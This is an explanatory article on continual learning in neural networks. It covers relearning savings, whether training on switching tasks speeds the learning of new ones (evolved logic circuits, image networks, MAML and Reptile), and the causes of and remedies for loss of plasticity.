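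A network may also reach the target sooner because it never fully forgot the task and so starts from a higher score. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tries to separate this head start from faster learning. It compares control models with models that had once learned a set of facts, and estimates the relearning savings for a fact with no measurable head start. The estimate was positive in every analysis, but it may rely on extrapolation. The paper also doesn't claim to have removed every difference in starting behaviour.

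The optimiser and learning rate should also be the same for both networks, or equally well tuned for each. An easy task needs a control too, since any network may learn it quickly. For arbitrary facts, retraining on some and testing on others rules out that the network just learned the answers again. Researchers who try to remove knowledge from models also use relearning as a test, because a model that regains the knowledge unusually quickly may never have lost it completely.

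Even with all these controls, savings measure the number of training steps rather than the distance between weights, and a network can relearn quickly from far away, as in the two-weight trough. To show that a network had stayed near a solution, researchers would also have to measure how far its weights were from the old and relearned solutions, and check whether the control network had to move further.

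## Does training on changing tasks make a network quicker to learn new ones?

Training on changing tasks can make a system quicker to learn a new task if the new task shares parts with the old ones. The clearest evidence comes from simulated evolution of logic circuits. The evidence from gradient descent is weaker, because most experiments compare a network trained on several tasks with one trained on a single task. That comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from the variety of the tasks or from training on them in sequence.

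A network can also relearn an old task quickly because it kept part of the old solution. Testing whether it has become quicker to learn new tasks therefore requires a task it has never trained on.

### Logic circuits under switching goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits while switching the goal back and forth between two functions:

- (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

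Every input is 0 or 1, and XOR outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Both functions need the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results. Kashtan and Alon called such goals modularly varying because they combine the same subgoals in different ways. The circuits developed a separate part for each subgoal, but randomly changing goals didn't seem to be enough to produce this structure.

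Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested how fast such circuits adapt. A string of bits records how each circuit connects its gates, and random mutations change the bits. A circuit's fitness is the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gives the correct output, and fitter circuits leave more descendants. In one experiment, the goal moved at random between three functions, where EQ outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal:

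- G1: (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)
- G2: (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)
- G3: (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

The goal could change every 20 generations, and the simulations ran for 100,000 generations.

When the goal changes from G1 to G2, a circuit that computes G1 perfectly gives the wrong output for 8 of the 16 inputs, those where w and z are equal. It scores 50%, while a circuit that always outputs 1 would score 75%. Yet after a few thousand generations of switching goals, circuits usually needed only one or two mutations to reach the new goal, and often reached it within a single generation.

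Circuits that had evolved under G1 alone took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt, and about five times as many mutations. But they had never evolved under G2, while the others had done so repeatedly, so the difference mostly reflects memory. Parter and colleagues found where the circuits stored this memory. In one circuit, changes at just two positions in the string, 28 and 31, closely followed changes in the goal. A mutation at such a position switches a whole part of the circuit from XOR to EQ and leaves the rest almost unaffected.

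The populations under switching goals were also less genetically varied than those under a fixed goal, so they adapted through useful mutations available to each circuit rather than through existing differences between individuals. That makes the result more relevant to a single neural network. However, the switching-goal circuits were less robust, since random mutations harmed them more than they harmed the fixed-goal circuits.

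### Goals the circuits had never met

To test whether the circuits could do more than remember old goals, Parter and colleagues gave them three kinds of new goals. Some combined old subgoals in a new way. For the three goals above, an example would be (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z). Others replaced one subgoal with a function that had not appeared in earlier goals, such as AND. The rest were random functions of the four inputs. They also ran competitions between equal numbers of circuits evolved under switching goals and under fixed goals, and recorded which group's descendants took over.

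| New goal | Takeovers by circuits from switching goals |
|---|---|
| Old subgoals in a new combination | About 75% |
| One new subgoal | About 70% |
| Random function | About 50% |

Chance would be 50%, so switching helped with new goals that had the same structure as the old ones but not with random ones. The advantage was larger for new subgoals that took longer to evolve from scratch. In a second model, RNA sequences evolved to fold into target shapes. The result was similar for new combinations (68%), but adaptation speed did not differ significantly when one part of the shape was new.

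The kind of variation mattered too. When the goals were chosen at random, the population usually had no good circuit that could adapt quickly to both. Parter and colleagues did find pairs of unrelated goals whose solutions happened to lie a few mutations apart. Populations that evolved on those pairs found the nearby solutions and re-adapted quickly at every switch, but they generally adapted very poorly to new goals. Fast re-adaptation to familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system will learn unfamiliar ones quickly.

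The circuits also lost this ability easily. Once the goal stopped changing, the share of possible mutations that were useful fell sharply within a few tens of generations, as long as selection even slightly favoured smaller circuits. Circuits that adapt well usually have more gates than they need for the current goal.

Changing goals can also help an initially random population reach a given goal sooner. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, found that in some cases this took far fewer generations with changing goals than with a fixed goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, propose a mechanism for this speedup, using a model that can be solved exactly. Neither result concerns adaptation to an unseen task.

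Alternating goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found that modularity did not increase in simulated gene networks under any combination of settings, even when only half of the network's output had to follow the changing target. The networks could still produce new outputs because they were sensitive to mutation.

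### When is a change of task modular?

The circuits' goals have obvious shared parts, but most tasks aren't written as formulas. A more general definition is based on the networks that could solve the tasks. A change from task 1 to task 2 is modular if some network N₁ does well on task 1, some network N₂ does well on task 2, and the two have identical weights except in one submodule.

N₁ may have a very high loss on task 2, because one wrong submodule can make every answer wrong. It is still near a solution in the sense that only that submodule has to change. The reversed yes-or-no task is an extreme case, where the submodule is the last layer.

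This definition counts the weights that have to change but ignores how far they move. It also requires only that N₁ exist, which doesn't mean that training will find it instead of some tangled network that does just as well on task 1. In a large network, the condition may also be too easy to meet. If a tenth of the weights is enough to do either task and the rest can go unused, any two such tasks qualify, because the whole working tenth can serve as the submodule.

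Repeated switching between the same two goals may not favour modules either. A non-modular network might need an even smaller change than a modular one for that particular switch, as with the unrelated goals whose solutions lay close together. A stream of goals that never repeats a combination of subgoals would prevent this, because no network could become specialised for one switch.

### Gradient descent with switching labels

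Results from evolved circuits may not carry over to networks trained by gradient descent, which follows a slope instead of testing random changes. In *Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting by Varying Goals*, Chen and Murata tried the idea on an image network trained this way. They used the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures throughout but changed the question, for example from "is this an airplane?" to "is this a ship?". After 600 passes through the data, the network relearned airplanes faster than one that had trained only on ships. This again tests memory, because airplanes were among the old goals.

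Their follow-up, *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2020), tested networks on goals they had not trained on. One network alternated between learning to recognise airplanes and trucks, switching after every pass through the training data, while another trained only on airplanes. Both then had 50 passes to learn to recognise cats or ships. The alternating network learned both faster, and its lead was larger for cats, which look less like airplanes than ships do. Networks that alternated among eight goals learned faster than those that alternated between two.

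Changing tasks did not always help. Networks that alternated between airplanes and deer, dogs or horses learned ships more slowly than the network that had seen only airplanes. The main comparison also used only one run of each kind. It measured accuracy on the training pictures, which shows how fast a network fits a new goal but not how well it recognises new pictures.

Modularity doesn't explain the gain well. The study's score compares the strength of connections inside groups of units with what chance would produce:

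| Network | Modularity score |
|---|---|
| Random weights (average of ten) | 0.142 |
| Airplanes only | 0.187 |
| Airplanes only, with all filter weights shrunk regularly | 0.200 |
| Alternating airplanes and trucks, with the same shrinking | 0.204 |

Shrinking the weights accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the airplanes-only and alternating networks, but the network with only its weights shrunk learned the new goals more slowly than the alternating one. In a later experiment, the researchers restricted the connections between modules while training on airplanes alone. This raised the score to 0.551, far above the alternating network's, and learning was faster than with ordinary training on airplanes but slower than with alternating goals. Although the learning rates differed between these experiments, the network with the much higher score did not learn fastest.

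Like straight-line distance, the score depends on how a network represents its function, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change the score without changing any output.

Besides the circuits, Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel grid, and reported that separate modules formed under switching goals. Informal attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. One, which used a simpler selection rule, produced networks without separate modules under both fixed and switching goals. In a small gradient-descent test, a network saw two handwritten digits, x and y, and had to output ax + by, with new values of a and b every ten passes through the data. Replacing one digit changed its internal activity about a fifth less than in a network that always output x + y. That suggests the network kept the digits slightly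 more separate, but the test had only about four usable runs and didn't measure how fast the network learned a new task.

### Training for adaptation directly

MAML doesn't rely on a changing stream to produce adaptivity as a side effect. With one step of adaptation, it chooses the starting weights φ that minimise

average over tasks τ of L_τ(φ − α∇L_τ(φ)),

where L_τ is the loss on task τ, ∇L_τ is its gradient and α is the learning rate for adaptation. The loss before adaptation doesn't appear on its own. In practice, the step uses some of a task's examples and the loss uses others, so φ has to help the network generalise from a few examples.

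Improving φ by gradient descent is expensive, because the calculation has to track how a change in φ alters the adaptation step, which involves the curvature. Reptile, the method of Nichol and colleagues, avoids this:

1. Pick a task and take k ordinary gradient steps on it, from φ to new weights φ̃.
2. Move φ a fraction ε of the way to φ̃.
3. Repeat with another task.

If k is 1, this is the same on average as ordinary training on a mixture of the tasks. With more steps per task, it settles somewhere else. Suppose there is one weight, a, and two equally common tasks with losses 2(a − 1)² and ½(a + 1)². The solutions are at 1 and −1, and the task with its solution at 1 has four times the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1, and with each Reptile update averaged over both tasks, the results are:

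| Steps per task | Reptile settles at | Average starting loss | Average squared distance to the solutions | Plain alternating training moves between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.36 | 0.74 and 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.99 and −0.31 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 and −0.99 |

More steps per task make the starting loss worse but bring the starting point closer, on average, to the two solutions. In this example, the informal argument that Reptile minimises squared distance becomes accurate once k is large. The last column shows training that alternates between the tasks without the fractional step. Each long block ends almost exactly on the solution to the latest task, which is as far as training can get from the other task's solution.

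With ten adaptation steps, MAML would instead start at almost exactly −1, because ten steps are enough to solve the steeper task from there. The average squared distance at that point is 2, which is larger than at any point where Reptile settles in the table. MAML trains for a low loss after a fixed amount of adaptation, which is close to training for speed, so its starting point can be farther from the tasks' solutions on average.

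### Two gradient steps in random order

Nichol and colleagues give more weight to another explanation, which also bears on ordinary training. Take two batches of data with losses L₁ and L₂. At the starting weights, their gradients are g₁ and g₂, and their curvatures are the matrices H₁ and H₂. The step on batch 1 changes the weights by −αg₁. By then the gradient of batch 2 is no longer g₂ but approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁, because the weights have moved. The total change over the two steps is therefore

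−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²H₂g₁.

In the opposite order, the last term is α²H₁g₂. If both orders are equally likely, the average change is

−α(g₁ + g₂) + ½α²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂).

By the product rule, the expression in the last brackets is the gradient of g₁·g₂, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. On average, then, two steps act like one step of gradient descent on

L₁ + L₂ − ½α(g₁·g₂).

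The extra term favours weights where g₁·g₂ is large, meaning the gradients point the same way. A step on batch 1 then also lowers the loss on batch 2, by about α(g₁·g₂). If both batches come from the same task, learning from a few of the task's examples improves performance on the rest.

MAML and Reptile both contain this term. With k batches per task, its size relative to the ordinary gradient is 2(k − 1)α for MAML and ½(k − 1)α for Reptile. The approximation holds only when αk is small.

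The derivation applies to any two small steps of plain gradient descent, as long as either batch is equally likely to come first. If one kind of batch always comes first, the extra term is H₂g₁ alone, which doesn't necessarily increase the agreement between gradients.

But the term gives a changing stream no advantage over a shuffled one. Over a whole pass, each batch comes either before or after every other, so the same calculation gives ½α²∇(gᵢ·gⱼ) for every pair of batches i and j. This holds whether the stream presents the tasks in blocks or mixes them, as long as both orders of each pair are equally likely. A difference can come only from the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out, which matter when the steps are large or the pass is long.

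Reptile avoids this because it keeps only a fraction, ε, of what it learns from each task. This multiplies the effect of one batch on another within a task by ε, and the effect of one task on the next by ε². When ε is small, the remaining effect is mostly agreement within tasks. Ordinary training on a stream of tasks has no such step, so results for Reptile don't show that simply changing the task during training would have the same benefit.

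### Reused features

A meta-trained network may do well on new tasks because its features already suit them, rather than because it has learned to change quickly. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues found that MAML's gains come mostly from reusing features in this way. When they froze every layer except the last during adaptation, accuracy on new image tasks barely fell.

Only the network's last layer had to change, so in that narrow sense it was near a solution. The shift was mild, though, because the new tasks were new classes of similar pictures. Lee and colleagues' surgical fine-tuning experiments suggest that changing only the last layer wouldn't be enough for every shift, since blurred or corrupted pictures required changes to the first layers.

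If meta-learning helps mainly by producing good features, ordinary training might produce them just as well. To test this, Tian and colleagues (2020) trained one classifier on all the training classes together, froze it, and fitted a simple new classifier to its features for each new task. This matched or beat MAML and other meta-learning methods on standard tests with a few examples per class.

Ordinary training fails on the sine-wave tasks because nothing in the input shows which wave it belongs to. The waves cancel out, so a network trained on the mixture learns only to output zero. But a network can learn cats and ships in the same run, because the picture shows which one it is.

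### Variety and order

A direct test of whether task order matters would need at least two networks, one trained on a sequence of tasks and the other on the same examples in shuffled order. Both would train for the same number of steps, with equally well-tuned learning rates, and then learn a task that neither had seen. A third network, trained on a single task, would show the effect of variety. Such experiments seem to be very rare, even in the large literature on continual learning from 2025 and 2026. Most of that work measures how well networks can still perform old tasks.

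Training on varied tasks can help even when the tasks come in no particular order. Gan and Isola's network had good solutions nearby after training on a mix of curves, without a changing stream of tasks. The circuits and image networks that alternated between goals were not compared with ones given the same goals in shuffled order, so variety could explain part of their advantage too.

A control in *Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* gives indirect evidence about whether task order matters. A network trained on trucks for 100 passes and then on airplanes for 600 learned cats about as fast as the network trained only on airplanes. Training on each task in a single block was therefore not enough to speed up learning, and the benefit depended on seeing both tasks repeatedly. Shuffling the tasks together would also provide that repetition.

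Chen and Murata varied how often the goal changed, which is the closest they came to varying order alone. The network relearned airplanes fastest when the goal changed after every pass, the schedule most like shuffling. When each goal lasted 100 passes and there were more than six goals, alternating made relearning slower than training on ships alone. But the networks also differed in how recently they had trained on airplanes. With ten goals, that was 9 passes earlier if the goal changed after every pass and 900 passes earlier if it changed after every 100. Yang and colleagues compared a fixed order with a shuffled one and found that the fixed order helped a language model, but they tested it on the same articles, not new ones.

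The strongest reason to expect order to matter is that some tasks contradict each other. If selection rewarded each logic circuit for its average score on G1, G2 and G3, the best possible circuit would always output 1, because at least two of the three goals require that output for every input. It would score 75% on each goal without comparing any inputs. Averaging these goals therefore removes the need for comparisons, much as averaging the sine waves cancels them out. Switching between the goals prevents this, because at any moment there is a goal that a circuit can fully achieve, and it can do so only by comparing its inputs.

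The tasks of recognising airplanes and recognising trucks contradict each other less completely. If the two tasks were shuffled together, the correct answer would be "yes" half of the time for a picture of an airplane or a truck, and always "no" for any other picture. The network would still have to learn to recognise airplanes and trucks to predict this, so shuffling might teach it much the same features.

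Training on tasks in sequence can also help a network that has a fast way to track the current task. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) analyses networks in which gates control how much different sets of weights contribute to the output. Gradient descent trains both the weights and the gates, but the gates change faster and cannot go below zero or above a limit. When tasks change over time, these networks form a reusable representation of each task, which the gates can select. The networks can then adapt to a familiar task by changing a few gates instead of many weights. If the task changed at every example, no task would last long enough for the gates to follow.

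Language models usually face a milder version of the problem, because the text tends to indicate the task. For example, a model can learn from shuffled data to continue French prompts in French and English prompts in English, without averaging the two. The argument from contradictory tasks therefore gives little reason to expect such models to do better when trained on a changing stream than on the same text in random order.

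## When does training on a changing data stream make a network worse at learning?

A network that trains on one task after another can gradually become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This is separate from forgetting, since a network can forget an old task and still learn the next one well. Most known cases involve long streams of tasks that have little in common, abrupt switches between them, and training that does nothing to keep the weights small or replace units that have stopped working.

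### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

A network that has lost plasticity may fail to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but still do badly on unseen examples of the same task. Liu and Mou call the first problem loss of trainability and the second loss of generalisability in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026).

Warm starting, which means training a network from the weights of an earlier run instead of random ones, can cause poor generalisation. A developer might do this to save time after collecting more data. According to Liu and Mou, Ash and Adams found in 2020 that warm-started networks converge faster but do worse on unseen data.

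A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its two inputs by a and b and adds the results. The new task is to add the inputs, so the right weights are a = 1 and b = 1. The only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, so the training loss is ½(a + b − 2)², and any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount here. With a learning rate of 0.1, the results are:

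| Starting weights (a, b) | Starting training loss | Steps to a training loss of 0.005 | Where training ends up | Answer for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 14 | (1, 1) | 1 (correct) |
| (3, −0.5), from an earlier task | 0.125 | 8 | (2.75, −0.75) | 2.75 |

The warm start has a lower training loss and reaches the target sooner, but it keeps an error from the earlier task that the training example can't correct. It is closer to a perfect fit of the training data but farther from the right weights (a distance of 2.5, against 1.4 for a start at zero). So whether a network is near a solution can depend on whether loss is measured on the training examples or on new ones. The example is set up to favor the start at zero, which happens to lead to the right rule.

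### Two thousand image tasks

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of plasticity loss. The researchers took 1,000 classes of ImageNet pictures and made each pair into a task, such as telling cats from houses. That gives about half a million possible tasks of similar difficulty, so a falling score across tasks means the network is learning less well. For each task, the network trained for 250 passes through 1,200 small pictures, and the researchers then tested it on 200 others.

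The experiment reset the output layer at every switch and compared the network with a linear one, which has no hidden layers. Resetting the output layer resets a linear network completely, so its performance can't decline over the sequence. If a deep network falls to the same level, its hidden layers no longer help.

The deep networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks. Well-tuned networks typically improved over the first tasks before they declined. By the 2,000th task, networks at every learning rate had lost substantial plasticity. Some were only slightly better than the linear network, and others were worse. Dohare and colleagues attribute the decline largely to a failure to fit new data, although poor generalisation can't be ruled out from the test scores alone.

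Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring adaptation speed. In each of 800 tasks, a network saw 60,000 handwritten digits one at a time, with the pixels scrambled in a new way for each task. Its score was the share of digits it classified correctly as it went along, so slow learning lowered the score. Again, the score rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily.

### A robot that stops walking

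In the reinforcement learning tests, a simulated ant-like robot had to walk forwards efficiently, and the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. PPO, the standard training method, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse.

The robot also failed when the friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The training data still changed, because in reinforcement learning they depend on the network's own behaviour, which changes as it learns. Dohare and colleagues blame both forgetting, because the network lost a good way of walking, and loss of plasticity, because it couldn't relearn one. They point out that researchers typically run such experiments for only 3 million steps, which is too short to see the collapse.

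### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same on the last task as on the first, so the network must be learning worse because of how training has changed its weights. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Some units stop working. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit is dead. Gradient descent can't change the incoming weights, because a small change to them leaves the output at zero, or the outgoing weights, because they only multiply that zero. On the scrambled digits, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks.

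Weights also tend to grow, which may make the curvature more uneven and so slow learning along the flatter directions, as in the two-weight trough. If the highest curvature became 100 times as large and the learning rate fell to match, progress along the flattest direction would be about 100 times slower. Liu and Mou describe another proposal that long training leaves the loss with fewer curved directions, so later training can make progress in fewer directions.

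Finally, a layer's features can become redundant. A common measure of this is the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the layer's output that lies along independent direction k. (These shares come from the singular values of the matrix of outputs.) If 100 directions matter equally, the effective rank is 100. Two directions with shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.06, which is barely more than one direction. The next layer then has few distinct features to combine when a new task begins.

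All of this could accompany plasticity loss without causing it. Dohare and colleagues tested several changes to training on the scrambled digits, which helps separate the explanations:

| Method | Loss of plasticity | Size of weights | Dead units | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Steady | Keeps growing | Increase | Falls |
| L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | Smaller | Stops growing | Still increase | Lowest of the first three rows |
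| Shrink and Perturb | Almost none | Stops growing | Fewer, but still many | Between the two rows above |
| Continual backpropagation | None | Stops growing | Almost none | Stays high |
| Dropout (switches off random units during training) | Larger | As with plain gradient descent | As with plain gradient descent | As with plain gradient descent |

Intervention experiments support weight growth more strongly than any other proposed cause of plasticity loss, because every method that stopped the growth also reduced the loss of plasticity. The evidence for low rank as a cause is much weaker, because networks trained with L2 regularisation or Shrink and Perturb had a lower effective rank than those trained with plain gradient descent, yet learned better.

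The evidence that dead units cause the loss of plasticity is mixed. Continual backpropagation removes them and works best, but it also keeps the weights small and the rank high. In a separate test, plasticity fell with all six kinds of unit tried, including leaky ReLUs, which can't die in this way because they have a small slope where an ordinary ReLU has none. Dropout made learning worse with no matching change in any of the measures, so there must be other causes.

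Small weights aren't always enough to keep a network able to learn. When Liu and Mou gave pictures of digits new random labels for each task, a four-layer network with L2 regularisation collapsed as quickly as one without it. The evidence that curvature matters is mostly correlational. Liu and Mou found lower sharpness with the methods that preserved plasticity, but those methods also change much else.

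### Why the Adam optimiser can make it worse

Adam, a very widely used optimiser, did far worse than plain gradient descent on the scrambled digits, and about 60% of the units died. One reason is how it reacts to a sudden change. Each step has the size

η × m / √v,

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. By default, m keeps 90% of its old value at each step and v keeps 99.9%, so v reacts much more slowly.

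Suppose a network has fitted its task, so its gradients are close to zero, and then a new task brings a large, steady gradient. After t steps, the step size divided by η is

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ).

This expression equals 3.2 on the first step and about 6.6 on the twelfth, so just after the switch Adam moves each weight by several times the learning rate per step. If both averages keep 99% of their previous value at each step, the expression becomes √(1 − 0.99ᵗ), which never exceeds 1.

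Dohare and colleagues used this 99% setting for the walking robot. It made the largest weight changes much smaller and the robot's walking much better, but performance still declined after the first few changes in friction.

### Three ways to preserve plasticity

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues introduced, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. Take a normal gradient step.
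2. Update a usefulness score for each hidden unit, which is a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
3. Every so often, pick the least useful unit in each layer, ignoring units that are too new.
4. Give that unit fresh random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

The new unit has no effect on the network's answers at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Unlike a dead unit, it has a nonzero output, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient and start to grow, and then its incoming weights can learn too. Its usefulness score also starts at zero, so the method has to protect new units from replacement for a while. In one network, the method replaced only about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 steps.

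Shrink and Perturb, from Ash and Adams, multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below one and adds random noise. In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor lowers the network's confidence without changing its highest-scoring answer. The noise can reactivate dead units.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a third approach, which penalises the weights' distance from their random initial values instead of from zero. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all of a dead unit's weights in proportion, so the weighted sum of its inputs stays negative and the unit stays dead. This may explain why dead units kept accumulating with L2 regularisation on the scrambled digits. A pull towards the initial weights gradually undoes the change that killed the unit. If each step closes 0.01% of the gap, the weights are halfway back after about 6,900 steps.

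On the ImageNet tasks, L2 regularisation kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks, Shrink and Perturb also did well, and continual backpropagation did best. On the scrambled digits, L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb helped only within a narrow range of settings and made plasticity loss worse outside it. The walking robot needed such a strong L2 penalty that it got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Adding continual backpropagation allowed a penalty a tenth as strong, and the robot kept improving, although the result was sensitive to how often units were replaced.

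### Gradual change instead of abrupt switches

The ImageNet and scrambled-digit tasks change completely from one step to the next. Liu and Mou argue that real change is usually slower. The word "sick", for example, has come to mean "cool" while keeping its old meaning. They therefore inserted intermediate tasks between the old task and the new one and measured how much plasticity the network kept.

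For pictures with random labels, they blended the labels. As α rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps,

- up to α = ½, label = (1 − 2α) × old label + 2α × uniform,
- from α = ½, label = (2 − 2α) × uniform + (2α − 1) × new label,

where "uniform" means an equal probability for every class. For other tasks, they blended the pictures themselves or trained on a mixture of old and new examples, with a growing share of new ones.

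When tasks switched abruptly, a four-layer network's training accuracy on randomly labelled digits fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each switch was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect, declining slightly after task 35. Steps of intermediate size gave intermediate results.

Part of the benefit of gradual change could come from the midpoint of each transition, where the correct response to every picture is to give all classes the same probability. This trains the network to erase the old labels. The run with the largest blended steps had only this intermediate stage, at α = ½. It did better than an abrupt switch but still declined, so erasing the labels can't account for the whole effect.

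Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a solution through any number of changes if each change is small enough. The proof assumes that each new loss surface is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the previous one, so a good solution always exists near the old one. A stream of real tasks may not have that property, and the proof leaves this important question open.

Abrupt switches also can't be the only cause of plasticity loss. The walking robot failed on a floor that never changed. In another experiment by Dohare and colleagues, a small network was trained to predict the output of a larger, fixed network while the inputs drifted, as slowly changing input bits flipped one at a time. The small network had only 5 hidden units, compared with 100 in the larger one, so it had to keep readjusting as the inputs changed. Its error fell at first and then rose, in some versions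 to the level of a linear model.

The streams also differ in length. Liu and Mou report collapses within 50 tasks and a milder decline over 100, while the ImageNet sequence ran for thousands of tasks. Liu and Mou's results are good evidence that the abruptness of task changes causes much of the damage in tests with random labels, but they don't show how a network would do after thousands of gradual changes.

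### Loss smoothing

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, blend the training objectives instead of the data. At step k after a switch, the network minimises

(1 − α) × old loss + α × new loss, with α = k/τ until it reaches 1.

After τ steps, training continues on the new task alone. The method needs some way to compute the old loss, but one stored batch of old examples can be enough.

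The experiments used 100 successive versions of CIFAR-10, with either scrambled pixels or swapped class names. Smoothing raised accuracy on both training and test images, and the gain was larger on later tasks. It worked best when blending lasted for 500 of each task's 20,000 steps with scrambled pixels, and 5,000 with swapped names. Blending for the whole task made the results much worse because the network never fully adapted to the new data.

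A simpler explanation is that smoothing just makes the first steps on the new task smaller. Patil and colleagues tested this by leaving out the old loss and raising the weight of the new loss on the same schedule. For scrambled pixels, this worked about as well as smoothing, so most of the harm there probably came from large early steps. It brought little improvement for swapped names, so the old examples themselves must have helped. With smoothing, the features just before the output layer changed much less after the names were swapped, and the network adapted mostly through its last layer, which Lee and colleagues found best to retrain when only the labels change.

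For a single switch, the damage from abruptness can fall mostly on old skills. Patil and colleagues adapted an ImageNet classifier to DomainNet, which contains sketches, paintings and other kinds of pictures:

| Method | Accuracy on DomainNet (%) | Accuracy kept on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | 75.9 | 14.0 |
| Smoothing over the first 5% of training | 76.1 | 50.3 |
| Smoothing over all of training | 76.4 | 83.9 |
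| Equal mix of old and new throughout | 76.2 | 83.9 |

Smoothing the transition improved performance on the new task by only half a point, but preserved far more of the performance on the old one. An equal mix of old and new data did almost as well on both tasks, so most of the benefit comes from continuing to train on old data rather than from making the transition gradual.

The effect on new learning was much larger in some reinforcement learning tasks, where networks learned first from recorded data and then from their own attempts. On a set of maze tasks, the average score was 46 with an abrupt switch and 83 with smoothing. On a set of running and hopping tasks, the scores were 70 and 74, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers chose the length of the blending period for each set of tasks using results on those same tasks, which somewhat favours smoothing.

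### Evidence from language models

Dohare and colleagues say they used small networks because running a long, controlled sequence of updates on a large language model takes a lot of compute. They expect plasticity loss to matter little when a model goes through only a few rounds of fine-tuning.

Liu and Mou trained the first block of T5-small, a pretrained language model, on a sequence of ciphers. Each output letter depended on the current and previous input letters, by a rule that changed with every task. When the rule changed abruptly, the model's score on new text, which measures overlap with the correct output, fell to 20% after 50 tasks. Mixing old and new examples during the transition prevented most of the decline. Resetting inactive units did not, which suggests that they weren't the main problem. Language models can therefore lose plasticity in principle, but a single block that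 learns arbitrary ciphers is very different from a model with billions of parameters that learns related skills. Among the networks trained on scrambled digits, the larger ones lost less plasticity.

Most evidence on larger models concerns a single update. The benefit that Han and colleagues found from weight decay during pretraining fits the idea that small weights preserve plasticity, but they measured it after one round of fine-tuning. Patil and colleagues revisited the harm from very long pretraining, using copies of OLMo-1B trained on 1.4 to 3.1 trillion tokens. Later copies did worse after fine-tuning when the switch to instruction data was abrupt. When the switch was smoothed, scores held steady or rose across the later copies, and the last copy gave the best result on one of the two instruction datasets. A constant mix of pretraining text and instructions also helped. So at least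 part of the apparent loss of plasticity in a heavily trained model depends on how fine-tuning begins.

### When earlier tasks help and when they harm

Training on a changing data stream can help a network at first and harm it later. Dohare and colleagues trained an image network on 5 classes from CIFAR-100, then added 5 more at a time until it had all 100, keeping the old images in the training data. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was more accurate up to 40 classes but then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, even though its training included weight decay. Training with continual backpropagation removed the deficit.

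Training on a series of tasks harms learning less when the tasks share structure. When Liu and Mou scrambled the pixels of handwritten characters instead of randomising labels, a four-layer network lost only about 10% of its test accuracy over 100 tasks. They suggest the network could reuse features it had already learned, whereas random labels for each picture leave almost nothing to reuse.

Spacing the switches further apart doesn't solve the problem if each one is still abrupt. On the scrambled digits, performance fell across tasks whether the scrambling changed every 10,000 examples or every million.

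The learning algorithm can matter as much as the stream. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a network with new random weights took about 125. Their final accuracies were nearly the same, so the earlier tasks had taught the first network something that helped it learn new ones much faster. Ordinary training on the same kind of stream left networks no better than a linear model.
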